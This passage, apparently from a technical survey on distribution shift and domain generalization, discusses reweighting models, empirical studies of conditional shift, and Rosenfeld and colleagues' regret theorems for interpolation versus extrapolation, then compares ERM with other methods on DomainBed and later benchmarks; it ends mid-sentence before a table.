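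The satellite rows use the land-use classification task from *WILDS*, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 and later. For images, the method compares the features that a network computes. With an ordinary ERM network, the relation between features and land use hardly changed. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) instead learns features that look alike in the two periods. It reduced the terms for changed inputs, but the term for a changed relation rose by about as much, so the total drop was 7.0 points, compared with 7.4 for ERM. The images and labels were the same in both rows, so the amount of conditional shift, and therefore how much of a drop reweighting could address, depends on the features used to describe the inputs.

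### Tables, places and missing variables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition on a larger scale. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five tabular datasets on income, residential mobility, public health insurance, taxi trips and road accidents. The shifts are mostly between places. Among 169 pairs of training and test domains where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs (the paper's introduction gives 80%). Some individual cases:

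| Shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Only the shift over time came mainly from changed inputs. When Liu and colleagues created a shift from younger to older people within California, the changed relation between inputs and outcomes contributed nothing to an 11.2-point drop. In five datasets often used to compare demographic groups, they also found that a model trained on the largest group, such as white men, did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group. Likelihood reweighting should work under these conditions, which resemble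 the subpopulation problems it came from, and it has trouble mainly when a model is moved to another place.

The 87.2% covers only pairs with large drops, so it shows what usually causes serious failures in these data, but not how often they happen. Each pair also has only one training domain. A learner with data from all the other states can average many relations, and Puerto Rico may be closer to some mixture of them than to California alone. The figure is therefore good evidence that correcting for inputs is often not enough, but weaker evidence about mixtures of many domains.

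Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of the changed relations. They could check this for Puerto Rico, where adding one census variable, how well a person speaks English, cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places, also attributes changed relations to missing variables and warns that the training data may then provide little insight into the new domain.

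In *Is it who you are or where you are?*, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) investigated why welfare-to-work programmes raised employment more at some US sites than at others. They reanalysed three sets of experiments from 1988 to 1994, with 69,399 participants at 59 sites. Each site had randomly assigned people either to a training programme or to a group barred from it. They reweighted the participants at every site to resemble the whole population on 23 characteristics, including previous earnings, number of children and high school completion. If differences in these characteristics were the reason the effects varied, reweighting should have made the effects similar across sites.

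Reweighting reduced the estimated standard deviation of the true effects across sites only from 6.0 percentage points of employment to 5.7. By the study's measure, 1 − (5.7/6.0)², the recorded characteristics explained just under 10% of the variation. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analyzed 680 replication studies and also found that covariates were insufficient to explain the differences between sites.

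The estimate of 10% is imprecise, however. The 95% confidence interval for the second standard deviation runs from 3.6 to 8.3 points. If the first is held at 6.0, the lower end would mean that the characteristics explained 64% of the variation, and the upper end would mean that reweighting increased it. Reweighting also reduced the effective sample size. The median site had 729 participants but an effective sample size of only 181 after weighting, and one site's fell to 18. Lu and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as features of the sites, are the main source of variation. Their point estimate supports this, but the intervals are also consistent with a larger role for the participants' characteristics.

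A new site could still lie within the range of the 59 sites even if those sites differed greatly for unexplained reasons. If a sixtieth site were comparable to the others, its average effect would have a 1 in 30 chance of being the highest or lowest of the 60. The chance that its effect falls outside the range for at least some kinds of participant would be greater, because a relation has to stay within the range at every input. Training on many varied domains therefore eases the second limit but does not remove it.

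### Hidden groups and hidden rules

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer a general explanation for these findings. A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable U that influences both the inputs and the outcome. If only its distribution differs between domains, then

P_d(x, y) = Σ P_d(u) P(x, y | u)

where the sum runs over the values of U. The relation between x and y can change from one domain to the next although P(x, y | u) stays the same. In a simulated example, the outcome rises with the input within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards. V-REx and group DRO behaved similarly. Giving the model summary statistics of each domain's inputs, such as the mean and quantiles, recovered the upward slope, and adding a recorded variable that carries information about U improved the predictions further.

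The formula is also a mixture, with hidden groups in place of the training domains. The example of states with different shares of graduates shows why a new domain can have proportions of the hidden groups that no mixture of states provides. How much negative weights help depends on how U varies. When every domain contains the same few hidden groups in different proportions, affine combinations of enough training domains can represent any new proportions.

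When U is a fixed feature of each domain, they offer no such help. Reddy and colleagues mention predicting who receives food stamps in states with different eligibility rules. A new state may have a rule that no earlier state had, and reweighting the earlier states cannot in general represent it. The variation that Lu and colleagues could not explain may be of either kind, since it includes both unrecorded characteristics of participants and features of the sites. So finding that the relation changed is not enough to tell whether extrapolation with negative weights could work.

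### Whether large models have already seen everything

Most of the evidence so far comes from tables with a limited set of columns. Liu and colleagues expect the relation between input and outcome to change less often in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what is needed to predict the outcome. For example, a photograph of a dog shows a dog in any country. For such data, the support limit is the main concern. A defender of the reweighting model can reply that the largest models train on so much data that little lies outside its support.

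Zhai (2025) takes this position in *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis on foundation models (very large models trained on huge datasets and then used for many purposes). He assumes covariate shift and writes that for foundation models "it suffices to study subpopulation shift". His first reason is that the pretraining data are so extensive that test cases of a kind absent from them are very unlikely. His second is that people normally fine-tune a model on data from a new domain before using it there.

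The second reason is true of much practical work, but it replaces the original problem with an easier one, in which the learner has data from the new domain. The first reason doesn't address changes in the relation between inputs and labels, which the assumption of covariate shift rules out from the start. In the same chapter, Zhai calls generalization under distribution shift extremely hard and explains why reweighting methods often fail even when the training data cover the test data.

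CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions, can be used to test the first reason. It recognizes objects in sketches and paintings far better than earlier models, which learned mostly from photographs in the ImageNet dataset. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether CLIP extrapolates from photographs or had trained on many such "renditions". They labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M, a web collection used to train CLIP, and trained classifiers on some of them to separate natural images from renditions. At a threshold strict enough for 98% precision, at least 7.9% of the collection, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet.

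Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, and it did markedly worse on renditions. Earlier work had removed near-duplicates of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, which seemed to be evidence of extrapolation, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of that cleaned dataset still consisted of renditions.

The experiment supports Zhai's premise in this case, because much of CLIP's success on an apparently new domain came from examples of that domain in its training data. It also shows that the model remains vulnerable when a domain is missing. Coverage is a matter of degree, however. By the strict count, ImageNet has about 5,000 renditions, so renditions were not outside its support, yet models trained on it did poorly on them. Zhai's definition of subpopulation shift requires only that the training distribution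 give the test cases some probability, so a domain can meet it and still be too rare for a model to learn much from.

Results from 2026 on tabular foundation models are more mixed. These models train on many tables, often synthetic, and then make predictions for a new table without further training. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) found that models whose synthetic pretraining data had better coverage near a benchmark task generally did better on that task, relative to other models. The models also differed in architecture and training, so the paper does not treat this as proof that coverage was the cause. *CausalArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that infer cause and effect from data, compared categories inside and outside each model's documented pretraining data. Coverage helped, but adjusting for it did not change the ranking of the leading pretrained models.

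*Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) pretrained 88 models, each on a single dataset, and tested them on 107 others. A model pretrained only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, did well on unrelated tables. Pretraining on a dataset from the same subject area as the test gave no advantage over pretraining on one from elsewhere, although some areas were better sources for all kinds of tasks. These results count against coverage of subject matter as the explanation for good performance on new datasets. Coverage of statistical patterns could still explain it, because tables about different subjects can have a similar structure.

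Transformers have also succeeded on tasks outside the training support. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), each task corresponds to a direction on a sphere, and a transformer trains only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. An angle of 180° would include every direction. When the angle was small, the model specialized in the tasks it had seen. From about 120°, it performed well on all directions, including those it had not seen. This is consistent with the support limit, which leaves a predictor's guesses in an unseen region undetermined, so they may be right. But reweighting the training tasks cannot explain the success, because every reweighting gives the unseen directions probability zero. The explanation has to involve both how the transformer generalizes from the tasks it saw and the structure those tasks share with the unseen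 ones.

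## Domain generalization as a repeated game

Data from a new domain, such as a hospital, can later be used for training. Group DRO and REx don't model this because their games are one-shot, so the learner can't revise its predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues use a repeated game in which the learner can refit its predictor after each new domain. They keep the reweighting model of shift, so their game still excludes shifts that mixtures of domains cannot represent. But a repeated game has a rate of learning, which can be compared between interpolation and extrapolation to see whether extrapolation is harder and by how much.

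### The rules and the score

The game starts from m known domains, a convex set of parameters β and a set of permitted weights. At first the domains only determine what the adversary can present, and the learner has not yet trained on them. Each round t has three steps:

1. The learner chooses a parameter β_t.
2. The adversary, who has seen β_t, chooses weights λ_t.
3. The learner pays f_t(β_t), its risk on the weighted combination of domains, and then sees the whole function f_t, including what every other parameter would have cost.

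Because risk is linear in the weights, f_t(β) = Σ λ_{t,d} R_d(β). The score after T rounds is the cumulative regret, the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single predictor in hindsight:

Regret_T = Σ f_t(β_t) − min_β Σ f_t(β)

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Each round represents a whole domain with unlimited data, so the game has no sampling error and tracks only how many domains the learner has seen. The game reduces to ordinary domain generalization when the adversary plays each training domain once, followed by the test domain.

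The score is much older than its use for distribution shift. The textbook *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) traces it to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, and its use in repeated games to James Hannan in 1957.

### Why the baseline is chosen in hindsight

Suppose the learner just tried to minimize its total loss against the worst possible adversary. Every round would then be a fresh copy of the one-shot game. With domains A and B from the line example, whose means are 0 and 2, the learner would play the group DRO answer β = 1 for ever, whatever it had seen. (Losses in this section leave out the noise term of 1, which cancels out of regret.)

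That policy is hard to defend if B turns up four times in a row. Staying at β = 1 incurs a loss of 1 each time, while a learner who moves to β = 2 after the first round incurs no further loss. The best fixed predictor in hindsight for this sequence is β = 2, with a total loss of zero, so the learner does better against the hindsight baseline by moving. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that a repeated distribution is more likely to be a sign of what comes next than the work of an opponent trying to maximize loss. In their view, one-shot worst-case analysis suits safety-critical uses but is too conservative elsewhere, and they offer the repeated game as a supplement.

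The baseline is a single predictor for the whole sequence. Like the learner, it has to compromise between A and B, so the learner may be able to match it over time. A stricter baseline that could change its predictor every round would have no loss on the line, and an adversary alternating between A and B could force a constant regret in every round. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) uses a different baseline, which is possible even in one round. It compares the learner with the worst predictor among those that did well on every training domain, and does not assume that the new domain is a mixture.

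### Follow the leader is ERM

A natural strategy is to play whichever parameter would have been best so far:

β_{t+1} = argmin_β Σ_{s ≤ t} f_s(β)

In online learning, this strategy is called follow the leader. It minimizes the total risk over all the domains seen, counting each round equally, so it is ERM on those domains. On the line, it predicts the running average of their means.

The table shows two sequences, both starting from β = 1. In the first, A and B alternate. In the second, C, whose mean is 5, appears four times. C is not a mixture of A and B, so the second sequence belongs to a game in which C is one of the listed domains.

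| Round | β when the means are 0, 2, 0, 2 | Loss | β when the mean is always 5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.78 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 7.78 | | 16 |
| Best fixed predictor | β = 1 | 4 | β = 5 | 0 |
| Regret | | 3.78 | | 16 |

In the second sequence, a learner who stayed at β = 1 would have a loss of 16 in every round and a total regret of 64. ERM has a loss of 16 only once, when it first encounters C. Its average regret is 4 per round after four rounds and would be 0.16 after a hundred, but the loss at that first encounter is 16 in both cases. Average regret can therefore approach zero even if predictions are very poor for the first patients at a new hospital.

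ERM also adapts more slowly when it has already trained on other domains. If A and B come first, their data stay in the average, and the losses over four rounds of C are then 16, 7.11, 4 and 2.56.

On the line there is an exact formula for the regret of ERM. When a domain with mean y arrives in round t, the lowest total loss that a fixed predictor can attain rises by (t − 1)/t times the squared distance between y and the average of the earlier means. From the second round on, ERM predicts that average, so its own loss is the same squared distance, and the difference of 1/t goes into the regret:

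Regret_T = Σ f_t(β_t) / t

For the first sequence this gives 1 + 4/2 + 1/3 + 1.78/4 = 3.78, as in the table. The formula also shows that a large loss adds little regret when it comes late. If C first appears in round 101, after fifty rounds each of A and B, the learner is at β = 1 and again incurs a loss of 16. Its regret rises by only 16/101 (about 0.16), because the baseline must also fit A and B, so its total loss rises by the other 15.84.

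If all the means lie between 0 and 2, no loss exceeds 4, so the regret is at most 1 + 4 ln T for every sequence. Orabona proves a similar bound, 4 + 4 ln T, for guessing numbers between 0 and 1 under squared error. The proof compares follow the leader with a hypothetical learner who can include the current round before choosing. That learner never does worse than the best fixed predictor. Follow the leader lacks only the current round's number, which moves the average by at most an amount of order 1/t, so its loss in round t exceeds the hypothetical learner's by at most 4/t. The sum of these differences grows like ln T.

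The argument requires only that the leader move less and less. It holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past and the adversary picks each number after seeing the guess.

### Mixtures: regret of order log T

The first theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues shows that no learner can improve on this rate when the adversary plays mixtures. They assume that each domain's risk is strongly convex, with a second derivative in every direction that lies between two positive numbers σ_min and σ_max.

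The bound also depends on g, the steepest slope that the adversary can always force. For each β, take the mixture whose risk has the largest gradient there; g is the smallest value of this gradient's length over all β. If both sides play as well as possible, the regret after T rounds is greater than

(g² σ_min / 16 σ_max²) ln T

This holds even for a learner who knows all the domains from the start. For A and B, the slopes at β = 1 are 2 and −2, and at any other β one of the slopes is steeper, so g = 2. Both second derivatives are 2, so the constant is (4 × 2)/(16 × 4) = 0.125.

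The proof shows that the adversary can add at least a constant multiple of 1/t to the regret in round t. It chooses its move based on how close the learner is to the current leader, the best fixed predictor for the rounds so far.

If the learner plays far from the leader, the adversary repeats the average of all its past choices. This average is also a mixture, and the leader is the best predictor for it, so the learner's loss is higher than the leader's. On the line, "far" means a squared distance of at least 1/(8t), and the extra loss is then also at least 1/(8t).

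If the learner plays close to the leader, the adversary chooses a mixture with a slope of at least g at that point. Moving the hindsight predictor down the slope by a distance proportional to 1/t reduces its loss on the new round by order 1/t. Its loss on the earlier rounds rises by less, because their total loss is flat near its minimum. In both cases the regret rises by the required order of 1/t, and summing over all the rounds gives the logarithm.

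The known upper bound for ERM is also of order log T, and it holds even against an adversary who can play any strongly convex loss with bounded slopes. Restricting the adversary to mixtures of a few known domains therefore doesn't improve the rate, which Rosenfeld and colleagues call somewhat surprising. ERM is minimax-optimal for interpolation in the sense that no strategy has a better worst-case rate. The two bounds still differ in their constants: for A and B, the lower bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.86 and the upper bound is 28.6. ERM's actual regret when the two domains alternate is about 9.4.

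The bound depends on how far apart the domains are, not on how many there are. For domains on the line, g equals the distance between the two outermost means, and the constant is that distance squared, divided by 32. Replacing B with C raises the constant from 0.125 to 0.78, and adding B back between the outermost domains leaves it at 0.78.

When one predictor is the best in every domain, all the slopes are zero at that point, so g = 0 and the bound is trivial. A learner who knows the domains can then play this shared optimum from the first round and have no regret. A shared optimum exists under covariate shift with a correctly specified model, and invariant risk minimization is designed to find one. Theorem 1 therefore gives no reason to prefer ERM to a method that finds the shared optimum sooner.

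Corollary 1 applies the same reasoning to one more round. After t domains, the next one adds regret of order at least 1/t, and ERM attains this rate. Rosenfeld and colleagues say this is, to their knowledge, the first bound of its kind for single-round domain generalization. ERM's added regret shrinks even if its predictions never improve, because by the formula for the line it equals ERM's loss in that round divided by the round's number. When A and B alternate for 1,000 rounds, ERM's loss is still about 1 in every late round. Its total loss is about 1,009.4, compared with 1,000 for the best fixed predictor.

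### Negative weights against an adversary who sees the choice

Rosenfeld and colleagues then turn to extrapolation, with weights as low as −α. Theorem 2 states that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this game, even when every domain's risk is strongly convex. The proof needs only two domains and a single parameter:

R_1(β) = β²

R_2(β) = β⁴ + β²/(2α)

When α = 1, weights of 2 and −1 give the combined loss 1.5β² − β⁴, which is non-negative for β between −1 and 1 but decreases without bound as |β| grows beyond 1. The adversary plays this combination when the learner chooses β strictly between −1 and 1, and plays R_1 otherwise. The learner's loss in each round is therefore at least 0 in the first case and at least 1 in the second.

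If at least half the rounds are of the second kind, the learner's total loss is at least T/2, while the total for β = 0 is zero. If more than half are of the first kind, the better comparison is β = 2, which has a loss of −10 in each of those rounds and 4 in each of the others. Its total is below −3T, while the learner's is at least zero. In both cases the regret is at least T/2, and a similar choice of comparison works for every α.

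Rosenfeld and colleagues also construct a regression task, with squared error, that produces these two risks. Both domains are therefore valid probability distributions, but their combination at α = 1 is not, because it assigns probabilities of −1/3 and −2/3 to the two examples that make up the second domain. These negative probabilities allow the squared error to average −10, which the second half of the proof depends on.

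The result also depends on how the baseline treats an adversary who reacts. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) distinguish an oblivious adversary from an adaptive one, whose losses may depend on the learner's earlier choices. They argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in the adaptive case, because it compares the learner with another predictor on the same losses, although the adversary would have chosen different losses if the learner had played that predictor. Their alternative, policy regret, compares the learner's loss with the loss a fixed choice would have incurred once the adversary had reacted to it.

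In the example, a learner who always plays β = 0 has a loss of zero in every round. At α = 1 its ordinary regret is still at least 10T, because β = 2 would have had a loss of −10 each time against the same adversary moves. But if the learner had actually played 2, the adversary would have switched to R_1 and the loss would have been 4. No fixed choice has a loss below zero against this adversary, so the learner's policy regret is zero.

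*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also calls ordinary regret inadequate for adaptive adversaries. But Arora and colleagues prove that for any learner there is an adaptive adversary who forces linear policy regret, for example by penalizing the learner's first move in every later round. If the adversary remembers only a limited number of past moves, the learner can achieve sublinear policy regret by holding each choice fixed for a block of rounds. This turns an ordinary regret of order √T into a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

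### An oblivious adversary and a hard optimization problem

In the third theorem, the whole sequence of losses is fixed in advance, so the adversary cannot react. Achieving sublinear regret is still NP-hard when negative weights are allowed. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and computer scientists generally expect NP-hard problems to have no fast algorithm.

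The proof turns a problem about graphs into a game. A stable set is a set of vertices of which no two share an edge, and finding the size of the largest one is a standard hard problem. Write A for the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of connected vertices and 0 elsewhere, and let β be a list of non-negative numbers, one per vertex, that add up to one. By a theorem that Motzkin and Straus published in 1965, the lowest value of

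βᵀ(I + A)β

is exactly 1/γ, where γ is the size of the largest stable set. In a path of three vertices, for example, the two ends form the largest stable set. Putting ½ on each end gives ½, while spreading the weight evenly over all three gives 7/9.

This expression is not convex in general, so it cannot be the risk of a domain in the game. Rosenfeld and colleagues write it as a difference of two strongly convex functions. With n for the number of vertices, the domains have risks

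R_1(β) = βᵀ(nI + A)β / (1 + α)

R_2(β) = (n − 1)‖β‖² / α

Weights of 1 + α and −α give back βᵀ(I + A)β. The adversary simply plays this combination in every round.

Suppose a fast algorithm had sublinear regret. After a number of rounds polynomial in n, its average regret would be at most 1/n, and so at most 1/γ. Its average loss would then lie between 1/γ and 2/γ, so we could use the learner's losses to estimate γ to within a factor of two. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a result from Johan Håstad that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every graph unless P = NP.

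Since ERM on mixtures is a convex problem, they conclude that the computational gap between interpolation and extrapolation is exponential. NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms if P ≠ NP, but a claim of exponential time needs a stronger assumption.

The difficulty in this proof is minimizing one known, non-convex function, which also has little to do with unfamiliar domains. The learner sees the same loss in every round, so with enough computing power it could find the minimum after the first round and incur no further regret. Practitioners routinely face non-convex problems when they train neural networks. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) defends assuming an "optimization oracle", a subroutine that returns near-minimizers, because simple methods such as stochastic gradient descent seem to find good solutions reasonably fast.

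### The √T bound and noisy ERM

Regardless of the learner's computing power, its regret against an oblivious adversary with negative weights is at least of order √T (Theorem 4). The proof starts from prediction with expert advice. In each round of this problem, several experts make predictions, and the learner combines them using non-negative weights δ that sum to one. The learner then incurs a convex loss ℓ, and its regret is measured against the best single expert. Regret of order √T is known to be unavoidable in this problem.

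Rosenfeld and colleagues define two risks, (ℓ + ‖δ‖²)/(1 + α) and ‖δ‖²/α, both strongly convex in δ. Weighting them by 1 + α and −α cancels the squared terms and leaves ℓ. A learner with regret below order √T in the extrapolation game would therefore also have regret below the known lower bound for expert advice.

The construction does not quite fit the game, in which the domains are fixed and only the weights change. The loss ℓ contains the experts' current predictions and the current outcome, so the first "domain" changes from round to round.

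The conclusion still holds, because three fixed domains are enough. Let β lie between −1 and 1, take α = 1, and let the risks be (β + ½)²/2, (β − ½)²/2 and β². These are the squared errors of a one-coefficient linear regression on three different examples. Weights of 2, 0 and −1 give β + ¼, and weights of 0, 2 and −1 give −β + ¼. If the adversary chooses between these two by tossing a coin before each round, the learner's expected loss is ¼ per round whatever it does. The best fixed predictor is whichever end of the interval the tosses favoured, and its expected total loss after T rounds is lower than the learner's by about 0.8√T, which is about 8 after 100 rounds and 80 after 10,000. There must therefore be some fixed sequence on which the learner's total loss exceeds the best fixed predictor's by at least that much.

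Plain ERM's regret is far worse than √T in this game. Suppose that the first loss is ½β + ¼, which weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1 produce, and that later rounds alternate between −β + ¼ and β + ¼. The sum of past slopes is then always ½ or −½, and ERM picks the end of the interval that minimizes the past losses, which is the worst choice for the next round. From the second round on, its loss is 1.25 per round. The predictor β = 0 would have a loss of ¼ per round, so ERM's regret is linear. *No-Regret Learnability for Piecewise Linear Losses* (2014) describes it as well known that follow the leader fails on linear losses in general, although its regret on squared losses is logarithmic.

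The difference comes from the curvature of the losses. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (2009) proves that when losses are strongly convex, a small change in the distribution of past data moves the best predictor only slightly. With linear losses, an arbitrarily small change can move it from one end of the interval to the other.

Adding noise keeps the leader from jumping in this predictable way. Follow the perturbed leader draws a random vector σ and plays the minimizer of

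Σ_{s ≤ t} f_s(β) − σ·β

This is a noisy form of ERM. Suggala and Netrapalli prove that, with an optimization oracle, its expected regret is of order √T even for non-convex losses, provided that the losses have bounded slopes and the parameters lie in a bounded set. More noise makes the choices more stable from round to round but makes each one worse, and balancing the two effects gives the √T. When losses are not convex, the learner needs randomness because an adversary can predict each choice of a deterministic learner and place a bump in the loss there. When losses are convex, a fixed penalty that discourages large moves can replace the noise.

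In the abstract of the published version, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe ERM, "possibly with added structured noise", as minimax-optimal for both tasks. The noise is unnecessary for mixtures, but plain ERM is not optimal when weights can be negative, and the claim then holds only for the perturbed version with its oracle. They conclude that regularization matters for extrapolation, and connect this to the finding by Sagawa and colleagues that group DRO networks need strong regularization.

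The upper bound of Suggala and Netrapalli also contains a factor of d^(3/2), where d is the number of parameters. The trivial bound comes from assuming that the learner is as wrong as possible in every round. Ignoring constants, their bound improves on it only when T is larger than d. For a neural network, this would require more domains than parameters, but benchmarks usually have only a handful of domains.

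Their guarantee also holds against an adversary who reacts to the learner's earlier choices but moves without seeing the current one. The linear regret in Theorem 2 therefore requires an adversary who sees the outcome of the learner's random draw before choosing the weights. In practice, a hospital's data would have to depend on the exact predictor deployed there, not just on the method used to train it.

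### Where negative weights do not change the rate

Theorems 2 to 4 show that extrapolation is hard for some sets of domains, but it is not hard for the three domains on the line. Their risks all have the same curvature, so any weighted sum of them whose weights add up to one has that curvature too. Such a sum equals (β − μ)² plus a constant, where μ is the sum of the means with the same weights, and the constant cancels out of regret. ERM is therefore still the running average of the values of μ, and the formula for its regret still applies.

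With weights on A and B as low as −1.5, μ can range from −3 to 5 instead of from 0 to 2. The range is four times as wide, so the constant in the lower bound is sixteen times as large, 2 instead of 0.125. In this example, extrapolation leads to more regret than interpolation, but the regret still grows as log T.

For any two domains there is a simple sufficient condition. The combination with the least curvature has a second derivative of at least (1 + α)σ_min − ασ_max, which is positive when

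σ_max / σ_min < (1 + α)/α

If α = 1, for example, the curvatures must differ by less than a factor of two. Every permitted combination is then strongly convex, and both the lower bound of Theorem 1 and the guarantee for ERM still hold. The constructions in the other three theorems violate the curvature condition. In the β² and β⁴ example, the ratio of the curvatures grows without limit as β moves away from zero.

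Under the game's own assumptions, the hard cases also depend on combinations that are not probability distributions. Rosenfeld and colleagues define the game with a loss that is strongly convex on every example. The risk on any real distribution is an average of such losses, so it is strongly convex with at least the same curvature. An adversary whose negative weights had to produce a real distribution therefore could not play the non-convex losses of Theorems 2 and 3 or the linear losses that lead to √T regret. Against this adversary, ERM would again have regret of order log T if the slopes were bounded. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that negative weights may produce negative probabilities, so they describe the adversary as reweighting risks instead of distributions. Their theorems are correct for that game, but many of the test "domains" it includes could not describe the data of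 any hospital.

Strong convexity is a substantial assumption. It holds for the average in the line example and for many linear models with a squared penalty on the coefficients, but not for neural networks, which most work on domain generalization uses. The gap between log T and √T also depends on it. If two domains had the linear risks β and −β, an adversary could force regret of order √T by playing one or the other at random, without negative weights. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that extending the analysis to all convex losses might close the statistical gap between interpolation and extrapolation. In the worst case over such losses it does, because mixtures alone are enough to force regret of order √T.

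## Does the optimality of ERM count against the reweighting model?

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude from their theorems that likelihood reweighting "might not be appropriate" for studying extrapolation to new domains. The argument has three steps:

1. If new domains are reweightings of known ones, ERM or a noisy variant of it is minimax-optimal.
2. In practice, ERM fails when the distribution shifts.
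3. The reweighting model therefore leaves out something that makes real shifts difficult.

The second step is ambiguous because "ERM fails" can mean that ERM has high error on new domains or that another method has lower error. Only the second meaning could conflict with the theorems, since optimality is a comparison with other methods. On the line, ERM trained equally on A and B does badly on C, but group DRO and REx make the same prediction and so do equally badly.

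The paper relies on both readings. To support the theorems, its introduction cites experiments in which no method outperformed ERM. Its conclusion cites "the observed failure of ERM in practice" as a reason to doubt the model. These statements are compatible if "failure" means high error, but then step 2 does not contradict step 1.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) reports that on most problems ERM is more accurate on new domains than specialized methods, but also loses more accuracy between the training domains and the new ones. Some authors judge methods by the size of this drop, which often makes ERM look worse. The specialized methods have a smaller drop partly because they are less accurate on the training domains, which does not benefit a user.

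### What minimax-optimality leaves open

Even a method that clearly beats ERM need not contradict the theorems, which concern the growth rate of regret on the worst possible sequence. Suppose a learner on the line always predicts the mean of the most recent domain. Starting from β = 1, its total losses over 100 rounds (without the noise term) compare with ERM's as follows:

| Sequence of domains | ERM | Repeating the last mean | Best fixed predictor |
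|---|---|---|---|
| A and B alternating | 107.1 | 397 | 100 |
| A fifty times, then B fifty times | 102.5 | 5 | 100 |

Every domain here is a mixture of A and B, so the reweighting model is correct. ERM has low regret on both sequences, as the theory implies, but on the second its loss is about twenty times that of a very simple alternative. Slowly changing domains, which Rosenfeld and colleagues name as a natural use for their framework, resemble the second sequence more than the first.

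The constants matter too, because benchmarks are small. Three training domains and one test domain make four rounds. For A and B, the lower bound on regret is then 0.17 and the upper bound for ERM is 6.5, so one method could do much better than another without contradicting the theory.

ERM's optimality also depends on measuring performance by cumulative regret. If the measure is worst-case risk, ERM is not always optimal, even under the reweighting model. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two predictors. One has an error of 0.3 on every domain, and the other has no error on half the domains and 0.5 on the rest. ERM chooses the second because its average error is only 0.25, although its worst error is higher. If the test domain could be any mixture of these domains, as the reweighting model assumes, group DRO would choose the first predictor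 and give the better guarantee.

Plain ERM can have linear regret when weights are negative, so its failures in practice would not be surprising even if the extrapolation model were right.

### DomainBed

The experiments that Rosenfeld and colleagues cite come from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), the paper that introduced DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that inconsistent experimental conditions explained many of the gains reported over ERM, so they ran nine methods, including ERM, on seven image datasets under the same conditions. In each run they held out one domain for testing and trained on the others, with 20 random settings per method. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

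They also compared ways of choosing the settings. A researcher can use held-out data from the training domains, or hold out whole training domains in turn. A researcher can also choose on the test domain itself, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider a valid benchmark. Some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Method | All datasets, settings chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on test domain |
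|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |

CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the network's features similar across domains, had the highest overall average. However the researchers chose settings, no method's average was more than one point above ERM's. On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimization was almost 12 points better than ERM, but only when the researchers used the test domain to choose its settings.

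These results are evidence against step 2 in the sense relevant to the theorems. But they don't show that ERM did well. Its accuracy on photographs from wildlife cameras not used in training was 47.2%, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether ERM is "simply as bad as every other alternative".

### Benchmarks since 2025

Recent comparisons mostly agree, though with more exceptions. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no alternative training objective was significantly better than ERM overall, and several were significantly worse in one of the two test settings. The closest competitor was ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ERM, but its 0.8-point gain was not significant.

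*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average scores of 59.8% for ERM and 61.9% for SAGM, a newer method, on four of DomainBed's datasets. Both used the same type of network, but ERM also reached 61.9% with a different one. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* raises a related doubt about whether rising scores reflect better methods or only stronger pretrained networks.

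Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ERM with eight specialized methods on data that combine sources such as video and sound. They also trained a model directly on the test domain to estimate how much accuracy was attainable. Four of their comparisons, in percent:

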